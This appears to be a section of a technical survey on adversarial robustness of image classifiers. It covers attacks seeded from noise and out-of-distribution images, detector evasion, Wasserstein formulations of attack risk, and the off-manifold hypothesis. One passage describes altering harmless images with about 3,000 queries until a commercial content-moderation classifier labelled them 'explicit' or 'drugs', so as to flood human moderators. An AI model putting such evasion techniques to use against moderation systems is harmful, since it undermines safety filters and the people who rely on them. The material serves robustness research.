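Training on plain noise corrected the overconfidence on noise images but not on images close to them. Training on attacked noise corrected it on both, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary test images. However, the test used the same kind of noise and the same bound as the training, and there was no benefit on photographs of unfamiliar objects. The benefit also varied between datasets. When Hein and colleagues repeated the scaling and clipping on networks trained this way, the network trained on house numbers still gave over 95% confidence to 50.2% of the images, compared with 3.4% for the CIFAR-10 network.

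### Attacks from OOD seeds on robust networks

In 2019, Sehwag and colleagues tested whether adversarial training, which gives protection around samples of P, also protects a network when the attacker starts from something else. They used 11 networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, some standard and some with published defences. For each network, they took OOD seeds from the two datasets it wasn't trained on, and also from VOC12 (photographs of common objects), 10,000 photographs from the Internet and 10,000 images of Gaussian noise.

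The attack was PGD with 100 to 1,000 steps, usually under an L∞ bound. The main measure was the target success rate, the percentage of attacked images that received the label the attacker wanted. They also recorded the mean confidence in that label. Against a standard CIFAR-10 network, success rose to 100% from seeds inside and outside P alike. The defended networks gave the following success rates for randomly chosen target labels:

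| Source of seeds | CIFAR-10 network, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 network, provable training | MNIST network, adversarial training | MNIST network, provable training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.1% | 3.9% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 22.9% | 15.1% | 97.6% | 67.2% |
| ImageNet | 44.9% | 23.4% | 97.2% | 72.1% |
| VOC12 | 54.9% | 26.4% | 99.3% | 68.7% |
| Internet photographs | 46.3% | 19.8% | 95.4% | 58.4% |
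| Gaussian noise | 87.9% | 29.1% | 100% | 79.0% |

Attacks that started from noise succeeded against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network almost four times as often as attacks that started from CIFAR-10 photographs, with a mean confidence of 0.86. On MNIST, adversarial training gave almost no protection against attacks that started from anything other than a digit.

Not every OOD image is a useful seed for the attacker. Handwritten digits were poor seeds against both CIFAR-10 networks, which Sehwag and colleagues tentatively attribute to the particular structure of those images. The advantage of noise over photographs also depends on the target label and the size of the bound. When the attacker had to reach the label with the lowest initial score, attacks on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network succeeded 5.1% of the time from CIFAR-10 photographs and 7.1% from noise, so noise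 lost most of its advantage. When the bound was raised to 16/255, attacks on the same least likely label succeeded 48.6% of the time from photographs and every time from noise.

An attack on a photograph also has to overturn a confident answer, while an attack on noise typically starts from an uncertain one. The adversarially trained network had a mean confidence of 0.93 on ordinary test images and 0.52 on unmodified noise. The 87.9% rate is still a failure, since the network should reject noise, but the ratio of the two rates probably overstates how much less geometrically robust the network is around noise.

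The provable CIFAR-10 result also needs caution because the network was attacked at a larger bound than it was trained for. Provable training minimises an upper bound on the worst loss within ε of each training image. Sehwag and colleagues attacked at ε = 8/255 but used a network trained at 2/255, because training at 8/255 left it with only 27.1% accuracy on clean images. Both the 15.1% and the 29.1% therefore come from outside the range the training was meant to cover. The MNIST comparison avoids this problem because training and attack both used a bound of 0.1, and attack success still rose from 0.6% with digits to 79.0% with noise. This does not contradict the proofs, because a certificate for a particular digit does not cover an image of noise.

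In a separate test, Sehwag and colleagues attacked Clarifai's commercial content-moderation service without access to the model's parameters. They started from 30 harmless images of digits, clothing and noise, all of which the service rated "safe". With about 3,000 queries on average, they altered every image so that the service classified it into each of the four other categories, such as "explicit" and "drugs". Someone could use such images to swamp human moderators with false alarms.

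### What adversarial training leaves open

These failures occur because the training objective only counts the loss within ε of samples of P. Two networks that give identical outputs in those neighbourhoods have the same training loss, even if their outputs are completely different everywhere else, so the objective does not favour either one.

The neighbourhoods are tiny compared with the cube of possible images. At the usual bound for CIFAR-10, each has sides of at most 16/255 and fills at most (16/255)^3,072 ≈ 10^−3,694 of the cube. The neighbourhoods of all 50,000 training images together fill less than 10^−3,688. Mirroring and shifting the images multiplies this volume by a few hundred, which makes no practical difference. In the rest of the cube, the network's outputs depend on its architecture and on how weights that suit photographs extrapolate.

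Volume doesn't measure importance. A designer who cares only about photographs can ignore almost all of the uncovered part of the cube, but an attacker who uploads files can submit any point in it.

### Detectors and training with OOD images

A designer can also leave the classifier unchanged and put an OOD detector in front of it. Sehwag and colleagues attacked two detectors for CIFAR-10. ODIN applies a high temperature to the scores and adjusts the input slightly before it measures confidence. The confidence-calibrated classifier learns to spread its confidence evenly across the classes when it sees synthetic images that stand in for OOD data. Both reject any input whose confidence falls below a threshold, which is set so that 95% of ordinary test images pass. This design is weak because an attacker who wants a confident wrong label already has to raise the confidence, and doing so also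 gets the input past the detector.

ODIN detected more than 78% of unmodified OOD images from every source. After an attack at 8/255, it missed 81.6% of the Internet photographs, and at 16/255 it missed 98.7%. It missed none of the attacked noise images at the smaller bound, but nearly all of them when used with a different network architecture. The confidence-calibrated classifier missed at most 47.5%, and even an attack with no bound did not bring its miss rate close to 100%. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the network's gradients gave PGD too little information to guide its search. If so, a better search might succeed more often.

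MagNet is a defence that measures how well an autoencoder, a network trained here to compress and rebuild images from P, can reproduce the input. Attacks on the MNIST version succeeded 32.3% of the time when they started from digits but at most 1.2% of the time when they started from OOD seeds, because the autoencoder rebuilt the OOD images so badly. This test of resemblance to P stopped inputs that a test of confidence might have let through. On CIFAR-10, where P is far more varied, the same defence let through more than 92% of attacks that started from OOD photographs and noise.

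Sehwag and colleagues then added OOD images to adversarial training, with the background class as their correct label. They used 5,000 images from one source, which for ImageNet is less than half a percent of the collection. Success from ImageNet seeds fell from 44.9% to 7.4%. Some of the protection extended to sources that the network had not trained on:

| OOD images in training | ImageNet seeds | VOC12 seeds | Noise seeds | Noise seeds at 16/255 |
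|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 54.9% | 88.6% | 100% |
| MNIST | 42.9% | 51.2% | 72.2% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 7.4% | 36.3% | 0% | 5.4% |
| VOC12 | 15.8% | 32.2% | 24.0% | 100% |
| MNIST, ImageNet, VOC12 and Internet photographs | 8.6% | 31.6% | 0% | 51.4% |

All columns but the last use the standard bound of 8/255. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell by at most 1 percentage point when training included one source, and by 3.1 points when it included all four. Training with varied photographs helped much more than training with digits, and the network trained with ImageNet resisted attacks that started from noise even though its training included no noise. But doubling the bound brought the success rate of attacks from noise back to 100% against the network trained with VOC12. Sehwag and colleagues acknowledge that robustness to *all* OOD inputs remains the main difficulty, and no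 finite list of sources can demonstrate it.

These defences date from 2019 or earlier, and networks have since become considerably more robust to norm-bounded attacks. In 2026, Salvatore and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks published as late as 2024. One of the strongest had a robust accuracy of 71.07%, but they could still turn random noise into inputs that it assigned to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. For most of the ten classes, these inputs still looked like noise. A detector that accepts anything above 90% confidence would accept all of these inputs. They took their networks from a public ranking by robust accuracy on photographs, so their work does not show how well current networks would do after the kind of OOD training that Sehwag and colleagues tried.

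### The region of confident predictions

Salvatore and colleagues were after an explanation for norm-bounded adversarial examples, and they looked for it in the full set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. For class c this set is

M = {x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9},

where D is the number of values in an image and p(c | x) is the network's confidence in c. They call M the network's perceptual manifold for the class.

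To sample M, they drew an image of uniform noise, moved it by gradient ascent in the direction that raised p(c | x), clipped it to valid pixel values and stopped as soon as the confidence passed 0.9. They repeated this up to a million times and measured how many directions the resulting cloud of points spreads in. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the cloud along its principal axes, the participation ratio is

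(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

A cloud that varies equally in three directions and not at all in the others has a ratio of 3. The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for CIFAR-10 photographs of a single class. A second estimate, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs.

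The gap also appears in larger networks. A standard ImageNet network had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, had similarly high ratios for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

Their explanation is that a set spreading in nearly all directions passes close to almost every point, real photographs included. They worked this out for a toy case in which M is a filled ellipsoid of dimension d with a random centre in the cube. Each coordinate of a random point and of the centre has variance 1/12, so the difference between them has variance 1/6 per coordinate. The D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent contribute 1/6 each to the squared distance. In the other d directions, the difference has a typical length of √(d/6), and only the part that sticks out beyond the ellipsoid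 counts. With R as the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes, the expected squared distance is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

For small d this is close to 512, the same as between two random points. Salvatore and colleagues chose semi-axes between 6 and 30 to match their estimate of the volume of a real network's M, and report that it falls to about 50 at full dimension. The formula gives about 11 there because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere, which ignores the short axes. Both figures are too large to explain the usual attack. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7.1, four times the largest L2 change that the 8/255 bound allows.

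The distance also depends on R, not only on dimension. If R is 1 instead of about 19, a full-dimensional ellipsoid is at a squared distance of about 468 from a random point, hardly closer than a low-dimensional one. M therefore has to be large in both extent and dimension to come near every point. M also can't fill the cube for every class, since no image can have over 90% confidence in two classes at once. Ten sets, one per class, would explain adversarial examples if they were so thoroughly interleaved that each passed close to any given point.

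Real networks fit the prediction. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, participation ratios fell as robust accuracy rose, down to about 250 for the most robust. As the ratio fell, the squared distance that gradient ascent covered from noise to M rose from near zero to about 600. In the few cases where a robust network had a particularly low ratio for a class, such as 80 for deer, samples of M began to look like the animal.

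### How far the geometry supports the link

If this account is right, norm-bounded attacks and attacks from static exploit the same sets. A perturbed dog and a patch of static that a network both labels "cat" would each lie where the network's cat region comes close to something that isn't a cat. The measurements support only a weaker claim.

The figure of 3,060 depends heavily on the starting points. Uniform noise has a participation ratio of 3,072, and estimating it from a million samples would give about 3,063. If a slight change to noise is enough to make a standard network confident, the samples will keep almost all of the noise's variation whatever the shape of M. The high ratio is good evidence that M is close to nearly every image of noise, but the measured distance then captures much the same fact, so part of the correlation between the two across networks follows from how they are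 measured. In the ordinary mathematical sense, M has all 3,072 dimensions for *any* network with continuous outputs, robust or not, because a small enough change to an input with confidence above 0.9 leaves it above 0.9.

The comparison with photographs has a similar problem. Salvatore and colleagues used photographs from P as the set of images people recognise as cats, but sampled the network's cats by starting from noise. If they had also sampled the network's set from P, by keeping the test photographs it labels "cat" with over 90% confidence, they would presumably have found a ratio near 10. People also recognise cats in sketches, in fog and under heavy static, so the human set is much larger than the photographs suggest. A person would still not call plain static a cat, but we don't need to estimate dimension to show that qualitative difference.

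The fixed threshold of 0.9 complicates the comparison between networks. Robust networks typically have a confidence of only 60% to 70% on photographs they classify correctly, so for them M leaves out most real cats. Raising the temperature of any network would shrink M, and could empty it, without changing any predicted label and therefore without changing robust accuracy. The size of M at a fixed confidence therefore can't determine robustness, although the two may be correlated in networks trained by similar methods.

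Some direct evidence supports extending the results from noise to photographs. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search for the "truck" class starting from photographs of other classes. The distances were slightly shorter than from noise, and networks with long distances from noise also had long distances from photographs. This is the comparison that matters for norm-bounded attacks, and it does not depend on any estimate of dimension. It is still a correlation, and adversarial training could produce both distances without one causing the other.

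Sehwag and colleagues' retraining experiment comes closer to testing for cause, because it deliberately changed how a network behaved around OOD inputs. With all four OOD sources in training, attack success from noise at 8/255 fell from 88.6% to 0%, while attack success from CIFAR-10 photographs barely changed, from 22.9% to 21.1%. This is compatible with Salvatore and colleagues' view that a smaller M is a precondition for robustness, but it counts against treating confident errors near noise and vulnerability near photographs as the same weakness.

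## Norm-bounded attacks as a limited shift of the data distribution

An attacker who perturbs every test image changes the distribution of the classifier's inputs from P to some other distribution P′, which depends on the attacker's choices. The norm bound limits how far P′ can be from P. With a suitable distance between distributions, the average loss under the worst norm-bounded attack equals the average loss under the worst distribution shift within the same bound. Other kinds of OOD input can then be compared with norm-bounded attacks by checking whether they fall within that bound.

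### The largest move in the best plan

A transport plan from P to P′ describes how to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability around. Formally, it is a joint distribution over pairs (x, x′) in which x on its own has distribution P and x′ on its own has distribution P′. The Wasserstein-∞ distance is the largest single move in the best plan:

W∞(P, P′) = min over plans of the largest ‖x − x′‖ in the plan.

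"Largest" ignores any set of pairs with total probability zero. Some plan always attains the minimum, as *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) notes.

Suppose P puts probability 1/4 on each of four points on a line, at 0, 2, 5 and 9, and P′ is the same except that the point at 2 is replaced by one at 3. One transport plan from P to P′ moves 2 to 3 and leaves the other points where they are, so its largest move is 1. Another moves 2 to 5 and 5 to 3, so its largest move is 3. Every plan has a largest move of at least 1, so W∞(P, P′) = 1.

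Classification also involves labels. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, treat each class separately. The attacker may replace the distribution of cat pictures with any other distribution within ε of it, and every input in the new distribution still counts as a cat. Under this rule,

max over P′ with W∞(P, P′) ≤ ε of the average of J(x′, y) over P′
= the average over P of the maximum of J(x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

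The second line is the quantity that adversarial training tries to minimise.

The proof shows that neither line can exceed the other. If the attacker moves each input to the worst point within ε of it, no input moves by more than ε, so the resulting distribution is one of those allowed in the first line. Its average loss equals the second line, so the first line is at least as large as the second. Conversely, for any P′ within ε of P, the best plan pairs each x′ with an x at most ε away, so the loss at x′ can't exceed the worst loss within ε of x. Averaging over all pairs shows that the first line is no larger than the second. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) gives essentially this argument for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values.

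If the loss approaches its maximum without reaching it, the attacker can only choose a point whose loss is as close to the maximum as desired. The equality still holds, but no single P′ attains it. The argument also requires the worst loss within ε to be a function that can be averaged, and this can fail for badly behaved losses. Pydi and Jog point out that neglecting this issue has led to incorrect proofs. For ordinary coordinates with a norm, they prove the equality for every Lebesgue measurable loss, which covers any real classifier. This difficulty does not arise for digital images because there are only finitely many of them.

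Pydi and Jog also compare attackers who follow a fixed rule with attackers who choose perturbations at random. Random choices give no advantage when the loss is upper semi-continuous, which roughly means that wherever the loss jumps, it takes the higher value.

As an example of the equality, suppose the points at 0 and 2 belong to class A and those at 5 and 9 to class B. A classifier that answers A below 3 and B from 3 upwards makes no errors on P. With ε = 1, the attacker can push only the point at 2 across the boundary, so the worst error rate is 25%. The P′ with a point at 3 also has an error rate of 25%, and by the equality no distribution within 1 of P has a higher one.

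### Limits on the average move

Other Wasserstein distances are based on an average rather than the largest move. Wasserstein-1 (W1) is the mean distance moved in the best plan, and Wasserstein-2 (W2) is the square root of the mean squared distance. A limit on either lets a few points move far if the rest stay where they are.

In the four-point example, a W1 limit of 1 lets the attacker move the points a total of 4 units. Moving the point at 2 across the boundary takes 1 unit, and moving the point at 5 takes just over 2. The remaining unit is enough to move a third of the probability at 0, which has to travel 3. W2 squares the distances, so after moving the point at 2, the attacker can move about three quarters of the probability at 5.

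| Limit on the shift | Worst error rate |
|---|---|
| Largest move at most 1 (W∞) | 25% |
| Root mean square move at most 1 (W2) | about 44% |
| Mean move at most 1 (W1) | about 58% |

The W∞ figure can never exceed the other two. If no point moves by more than ε, the average move is also at most ε, so the other two limits allow every shift that the W∞ limit allows. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* concludes that robustness to norm-bounded attacks is a weaker requirement than the usual kind of distributional robustness. Staib and Jegelka start from the same relation in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*.

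The difference is large for images. The usual CIFAR-10 bound allows an L2 change of at most 1.74, and two random points in the cube are about 22.6 apart. A W1 limit of 1.74 would let an attacker move 7.7% of all photographs a distance of 22.6, since 0.077 × 22.6 ≈ 1.74. Under a W2 limit of 1.74, the share is 0.6%. An attacker limited only on average can therefore replace some photographs with completely different images, which a norm-bounded attacker cannot do.

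W∞ is sensitive to rare events. Suppose that P′ is the same as P except that one image in a million is random static. Among the 3,072 values in a static image, at least one will almost certainly differ from the matching value in any given photograph by about half the brightness range or more. Measured in L∞, the W∞ distance between P and P′ is therefore at least about 0.5, or 16 times the usual ε. This puts P′ far outside the ball, even though the change would alter average accuracy by at most 0.0001 percentage points.

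### What the ball leaves out

A one-pixel shift can be large in these norms. If a 32 × 32 RGB picture is black on the left and white on the right, moving the edge one pixel to the left turns one column of 32 pixels from black to white. The picture still shows the same edge, but the L∞ change is 1, about 32 times the usual bound of 8/255. The L2 change is √(32 × 3) ≈ 9.8, more than five times the largest L2 change that bound allows.

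Moving even a faint edge by one pixel takes the image out of the ball if the two sides differ by more than 8 brightness steps. Turning an overturned bus by a few degrees moves all its edges at once. Brightening the whole picture by 9 steps also takes it out of the ball, provided that no value hits the maximum.

The distance between *distributions* can be small even when every image has moved a long way. Suppose that P contains images with the edge at every position, all equally likely, and that each image wraps around at its borders. Moving every edge one pixel to the left then gives back exactly P. W∞ is zero because the best transport plan pairs each new image with the identical old one, rather than with the image it was made from.

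An attacker can instead choose the direction separately for each picture. If a classifier fails only when the edge is at position 10, the attacker can move the edges at 9 and 11 to position 10 and leave the others alone, which triples the error rate. Every picture the attacker submits is a plausible sample of P, but the new distribution has no edges at positions 9 and 11, and its L∞ distance from P is a full black-to-white change. The attacks by Madan and colleagues, who moved a virtual camera within its training range, work similarly. Such attacks move the distribution away from P by changing how often inputs occur, and no single input has to look unusual.

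### Inputs whose true label has changed

The equality holds only because each input keeps the label of its seed, whatever the image shows. If a perturbation within ε turns a 3 into a clear 8, the formula still counts a prediction of 8 as an error.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, studied attacks that exploit this. An ordinary adversarial example changes the classifier's answer but not the true label. An invariance-based adversarial example x* changes the true label but not the answer:

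o(x*) ≠ o(x) and f(x*) = f(x).

The extreme case is a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. It is perfectly stable because no perturbation can change its answer, but it misclassifies every image from any other class. A less extreme case is an MNIST classifier that first turns each pixel black or white, depending on whether its value is above 0.5. This step makes the classifier very stable under L∞ attacks, but Jacobsen and colleagues show that it can also make a 1 and a 4 identical, even though a person can easily tell the original images apart.

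Suppose that x and x* lie within ε of each other but have different true labels, and that the classifier is right about x. To be right about x* too, it must change its answer inside the ε-ball around x, which robust accuracy counts as a failure at x. No amount of training can make it both robust at x and correct about x*. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) argued in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that defences against small perturbations therefore make a network less accurate on invariance-based examples when ε is too large for the data.

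A smaller ε removes the conflict but leaves out more of the changes that preserve the label. A distance that matched human perception could in principle avoid this trade-off, but *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) cites Tramèr and colleagues for the point that finding one is as hard as building a network that reproduces human labels. If a distance always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, finding the nearest labelled image would be enough to classify any other.

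Pydi and Jog give the corresponding condition for two classes. Error under attack can be zero only if the classes are at least 2ε apart. If they are closer, the attacker can move an input from each class to the same point, and the classifier must get one of them wrong. An alternative definition avoids this by comparing the answer at x* with the true label of x* itself. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) calls this alternative exact-in-the-ball risk and the usual definition constant-in-the-ball risk. The alternative is closer to what a designer wants, but it requires a true label for every point in the ball.

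The paper by Jacobsen and colleagues includes a synthetic task in which every input has an exact label. The inputs are points in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres around the same centre, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. Their classifier measures the distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates, and it is almost always right on random points. An attacker can take a point on the inner sphere and enlarge only the ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere, which changes the correct label but not the classifier's answer. A typical point has to move about 0.70 this way, compared with 0.3 along the shortest path between the spheres.

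### Human labels on attacked images

Jacobsen and colleagues also looked for label changes in MNIST. For each test digit, they searched rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training digits of other classes for a close match, then changed the test digit to resemble it. One version allowed an L∞ change of up to 0.3, a standard bound for this dataset. The other could change a pixel by any amount but tried to change as few as possible, with an average of about 26 of the 784. Forty people labelled a mixture of attacked and unmodified digits.

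| | Most common human label changed | At least 70% agreed on a new label |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ change of 0.3 | 21 of 100 | 14 of 100 |
| Few pixels changed | 55 of 100 | 48 of 100 |

All the evaluators labelled 98 of the 100 unmodified digits correctly, so careless labelling doesn't explain these results. A bound of 0.3 therefore includes digits that people assign to a new class, although Goodfellow and colleagues had found digits altered by up to 0.25 easy to read. Their perturbations followed the network's gradient and looked like texture, while the ones shown to these evaluators imitated another digit. A bound preserves labels only if even the worst perturbation it allows does so, and an attack on a standard network may never produce that perturbation.

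The evidence that robust training made the networks *worse* is weaker. On the successful L∞ images, nearly all the networks, including an undefended one, kept the original label every time. Only the few-pixel attack separated the defended networks from the undefended one. The undefended network agreed with the new human label on 54% of the 55 successful images (about 30), while a network built to resist few-pixel attacks agreed on 38% (about 21). Another defended network agreed on 58%. The conflict follows from the definitions, but these small tests of 2019 networks don't show how large it is in practice.

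The question is harder to settle this way for photographs. Jacobsen and colleagues give one ImageNet example, a picture labelled "tennis ball" that also contains a strawberry. Removing the tennis ball changes the picture by an L2 norm of 23.2, while a nearly invisible perturbation of the same picture has a norm of 24.3. Any L2 ball around the original that is large enough to include the nearly invisible change therefore also includes the picture without the tennis ball.

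Addepalli and colleagues treat CIFAR-10 attacks with an L∞ bound of 8/255 as imperceptible. They report that at 16/255, some attacked images look partly like another class, such as a frog with features of a deer, and that at 32/255, the attack often makes the image look like a different class altogether. Gradient attacks on an adversarially trained network tend to add features of the target class, while random-search attacks with the same bound can leave the object looking unchanged.

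Ordinary adversarial training at the larger bound teaches the network to classify the half-deer as a frog. When Addepalli and colleagues raised the training bound from 8/255 to 16/255, accuracy on clean images fell from 81.1% to 64.9% with PGD training and from 80.5% to 71.6% with a stronger method. Changed labels may account for part of the drop, but a larger bound is also harder to satisfy. Their own method relaxes this requirement for some images by replacing the human label, as the training target, with a blend of the network's predictions on the clean image and on a heavily perturbed one.

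Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, questioned whether even perturbations limited to 8/255 preserve labels. In a small study, they asked people to label attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best network. Some of these images no longer fit their original labels, so they estimated human accuracy under this attack at about 90%. The network's robust accuracy was about 74%, the highest reported at the time.

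If that estimate is right, better training could have closed a gap of about 16 percentage points, not 26. A network that scored 100% would be giving some images labels that people reject. The 90% doesn't measure how robust human vision is, because the attack used the network's gradients to find images that fool the network. Nobody has equivalent gradients for a person, but an attack optimised against people might lower their accuracy further.

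### What robustness in the ball guarantees outside it

The equality guarantees that if a certificate covers 60% of P at ε, accuracy is at least 60% on every distribution within ε of P, provided that each input keeps its label when perturbed. Robust accuracy estimated by running attacks gives no such guarantee. Accuracy on a distribution farther than ε from P could take any value.

A trained network also has to extend its robustness from the training images to the rest of P. Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, deal with both steps in one bound. Suppose that moving the training images by up to 2r changes the loss by at most κ on average. Let the worst average loss over distributions within r of P, in W∞, exceed the average loss on the training images by some gap. With probability at least 1 − θ, the gap is at most

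κ + M · √( [(2d)^(2D/r² + 1) · log 2 + 2 log(1/θ)] / n ),

where n is the number of training images, d the number of values per image, M the maximum loss, and D the largest L1 distance (sum of absolute differences) between two inputs.

The term κ is what one would expect from the equality. The square root comes from having only n images, and for photographs it is enormous. CIFAR-10 has d = 3,072, and D can be as large as 3,072. At r = 8/255, the power of 2d is about 10^23,600,000, while n is only 50,000. Even at r = 1, which covers the entire cube, the power is about 10^23,000. Since the loss can't exceed M anyway, the bound guarantees nothing for CIFAR-10 at any radius. It supports the general idea that stability near the training images helps under small shifts, but it can't be used to predict a network's accuracy.

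Yi and colleagues also acknowledge that their bounds are vacuous for distributions far from P, because a network can't be stable over a very large radius without becoming nearly constant. Their example is ImageNet-R, a collection of cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, in which most pixels differ from those of any photograph. For shifts measured by W2, they require stability over a radius of 2r/κ, or 20r when κ = 0.1, because a limit on the average distance lets some inputs move much farther than r.

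In their experiments, adversarial training did improve accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which contain artificially corrupted photographs. These corruptions leave the object in place, unlike the changes in ImageNet-R.

Larger tests have since covered more kinds of shift. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attacked hundreds of robust networks on shifted datasets and with attacks they had not been trained against. Robustness fell considerably in both settings, but networks with higher robust accuracy on P generally remained more robust. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a collection of non-norm-bounded attacks on ImageNet classifiers. Its revised version reports that existing robustness measures did not capture performance on these attacks, and that other training strategies worked better than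 the standard defences.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Among networks trained in similar ways, a better score inside the ball may well indicate a better score outside it, but a network trained differently can do well outside the ball without excelling inside it. Both benchmarks predate 2025, so we can infer little from their scores about the best networks of 2026.

Adversarial training can also make a network worse under some shifts. In many datasets, a feature that doesn't determine the label is correlated with it. In Waterbirds, for example, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land, and a classifier that relies on the background fails when the bird and background don't match. Moayeri and colleagues (2022) found that adversarial training can increase this reliance, according to *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*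 (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026), which studies when this happens.

They gave a linear classifier two features with Gaussian noise. The core feature always agrees with the label, while the spurious feature agrees with it in a share ζ of the training data but only half the time in the test data. They fitted a classifier, perturbed the training data against it, fitted a second classifier to the perturbed data, and compared the two on the test data. L2 perturbations brought no consistent gain. L∞ perturbations helped when the correlation was moderate, or when it was strong but the core feature was easier to separate, and did harm when the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate.

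A rough calculation that ignores changes in the spread of the data shows why. Suppose the core feature averages 1 in the direction of the correct label, and the spurious feature averages 1.5 when it agrees with the label and −1.5 when it doesn't. With ζ = 0.75, the spurious feature's overall average is 1.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.75. An L∞ perturbation of 0.1 lowers both averages by 0.1, so the core feature loses 10% of its signal and the spurious feature loses 13%. The new classifier should then rely less on the spurious feature. With ζ = 0.95, the spurious average is 1.35 and falls by only 7%, so the classifier should rely more on the spurious feature. If the core feature averages 2 instead of 1, it loses only 5%, and the classifier should again rely less on the spurious feature.

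Wang and colleagues obtained the same pattern when they perturbed the data at every training step, as real adversarial training does. All their experiments used two-dimensional synthetic data. They note that separability is difficult to measure in real images, so a designer can't yet use the result to predict whether adversarial training will help a given image classifier under a given shift.

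## Whether norm-bounded adversarial examples leave the data distribution

A norm bound keeps a perturbed image close to a real photograph, but the image can still be an implausible sample of P. Many researchers believe that norm-bounded attacks usually produce such images and succeed for this reason. If so, most norm-bounded adversarial examples are OOD in the result sense, and a system that reliably recognised OOD inputs would stop them.

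### The off-manifold hypothesis

Researchers call this belief the off-manifold hypothesis. They usually assume that natural images lie near a surface with few dimensions, called the data manifold. A few numbers can describe a small move along it, such as turning the object slightly or dimming the light. Salvatore and colleagues estimated about 20 dimensions for CIFAR-10 photographs of a single class, while the cube of possible pixel values has 3,072.

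The hypothesis combines four claims:

1. Natural images lie on or very near such a surface.
2. Training determines the classifier's answers near the surface and leaves them open elsewhere.
3. A norm-bounded attack moves the image off the surface.
4. The attack succeeds because the image has left the surface, so equally small moves along the surface would seldom cause an error.

The first claim is widely accepted for photographs, and the second follows from a training objective that includes only the loss on samples from P. The third and fourth need evidence, and the third could be true without the fourth, because an attack might leave the surface even if it would work just as well by staying on it.

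Even if all four claims hold, the attacked image may not be OOD. Camera noise moves every real photograph slightly off the surface, so P covers a thin region around the surface. An attacked image is implausible under P only if it is farther from the surface than ordinary noise would move it, or if its perturbation differs from ordinary noise in some other way.

### How much of a perturbation lies along the surface

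A random perturbation is almost entirely off-manifold. Close to a given image, treat the surface as flat and choose axes so that the first d of the n axes run along it. A random direction favours no axis, so each axis carries 1/n of the squared length on average. The share along the surface is

d/n = 20/3,072 ≈ 0.65%.

A random perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.74, the largest that the usual bound of 8/255 allows, would move the image about 0.14 along the surface and 1.73 away from it. The movement along the surface is about 8% of the perturbation's length.

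Random noise therefore moves an input as far off the surface as any attack could, but Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found PGD far more effective than Gaussian noise of the same length. Distance from the surface can't explain the errors by itself, so the direction must matter too.

An attacker chooses the direction by following the gradient of the loss, which has a part g∥ along the surface and a part g⊥ perpendicular to it. If the loss is roughly linear within an L2 ball, the best perturbation points along the gradient, and the share of its squared length along the surface is

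‖g∥‖² / (‖g∥‖² + ‖g⊥‖²).

Suppose the loss is r times as steep along each of the 20 surface directions as along each of the other 3,052. The share becomes 20r² / (20r² + 3,052), which is 0.65% for r = 1, 40% for r = 10 and less than 0.01% for r = 0.1. It would be reasonable to expect a large r, since moving along the surface eventually turns a cat into a dog. Counting dimensions therefore can't establish the third claim for adversarial perturbations, and researchers have to measure where attacks go.

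### Attacks on a known surface

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, made a dataset whose images lie on a surface they knew exactly. They took the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them to make 28 × 28 pixel images. For each letter in each font, the surface is the six-dimensional set of all images these transformations can produce. They ran PGD with an L∞ bound of 0.3, then searched the transformations for the point on the surface nearest to each attacked image. The nearest point was almost always the original test image, so the attack had left the surface nearly at right angles.

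They found the same for EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. Nobody knows its true surface, so they approximated it near each image with a flat patch through that image's 50 nearest neighbours.

These measurements support the third claim but provide little evidence about the fourth, because random noise would give almost the same result. Six dimensions out of 784 contain 0.8% of a random perturbation's squared length. Even 50 dimensions contain only 6.4%, so the component perpendicular to the patch still has about 97% of the perturbation's length.

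The fourth claim requires a comparison with attacks that stay on the surface. Stutz and colleagues perturbed the transformation parameters, or the input code of a generative model trained on a single class, instead of the pixels. They call x̃ an on-manifold adversarial example for an image with label y if

f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′,

where p(y | x̃) is the probability of label y given x̃ under the data distribution. The distribution itself thus supplies the true label, with no need for a human judge, although this only works for inputs that the distribution can produce.

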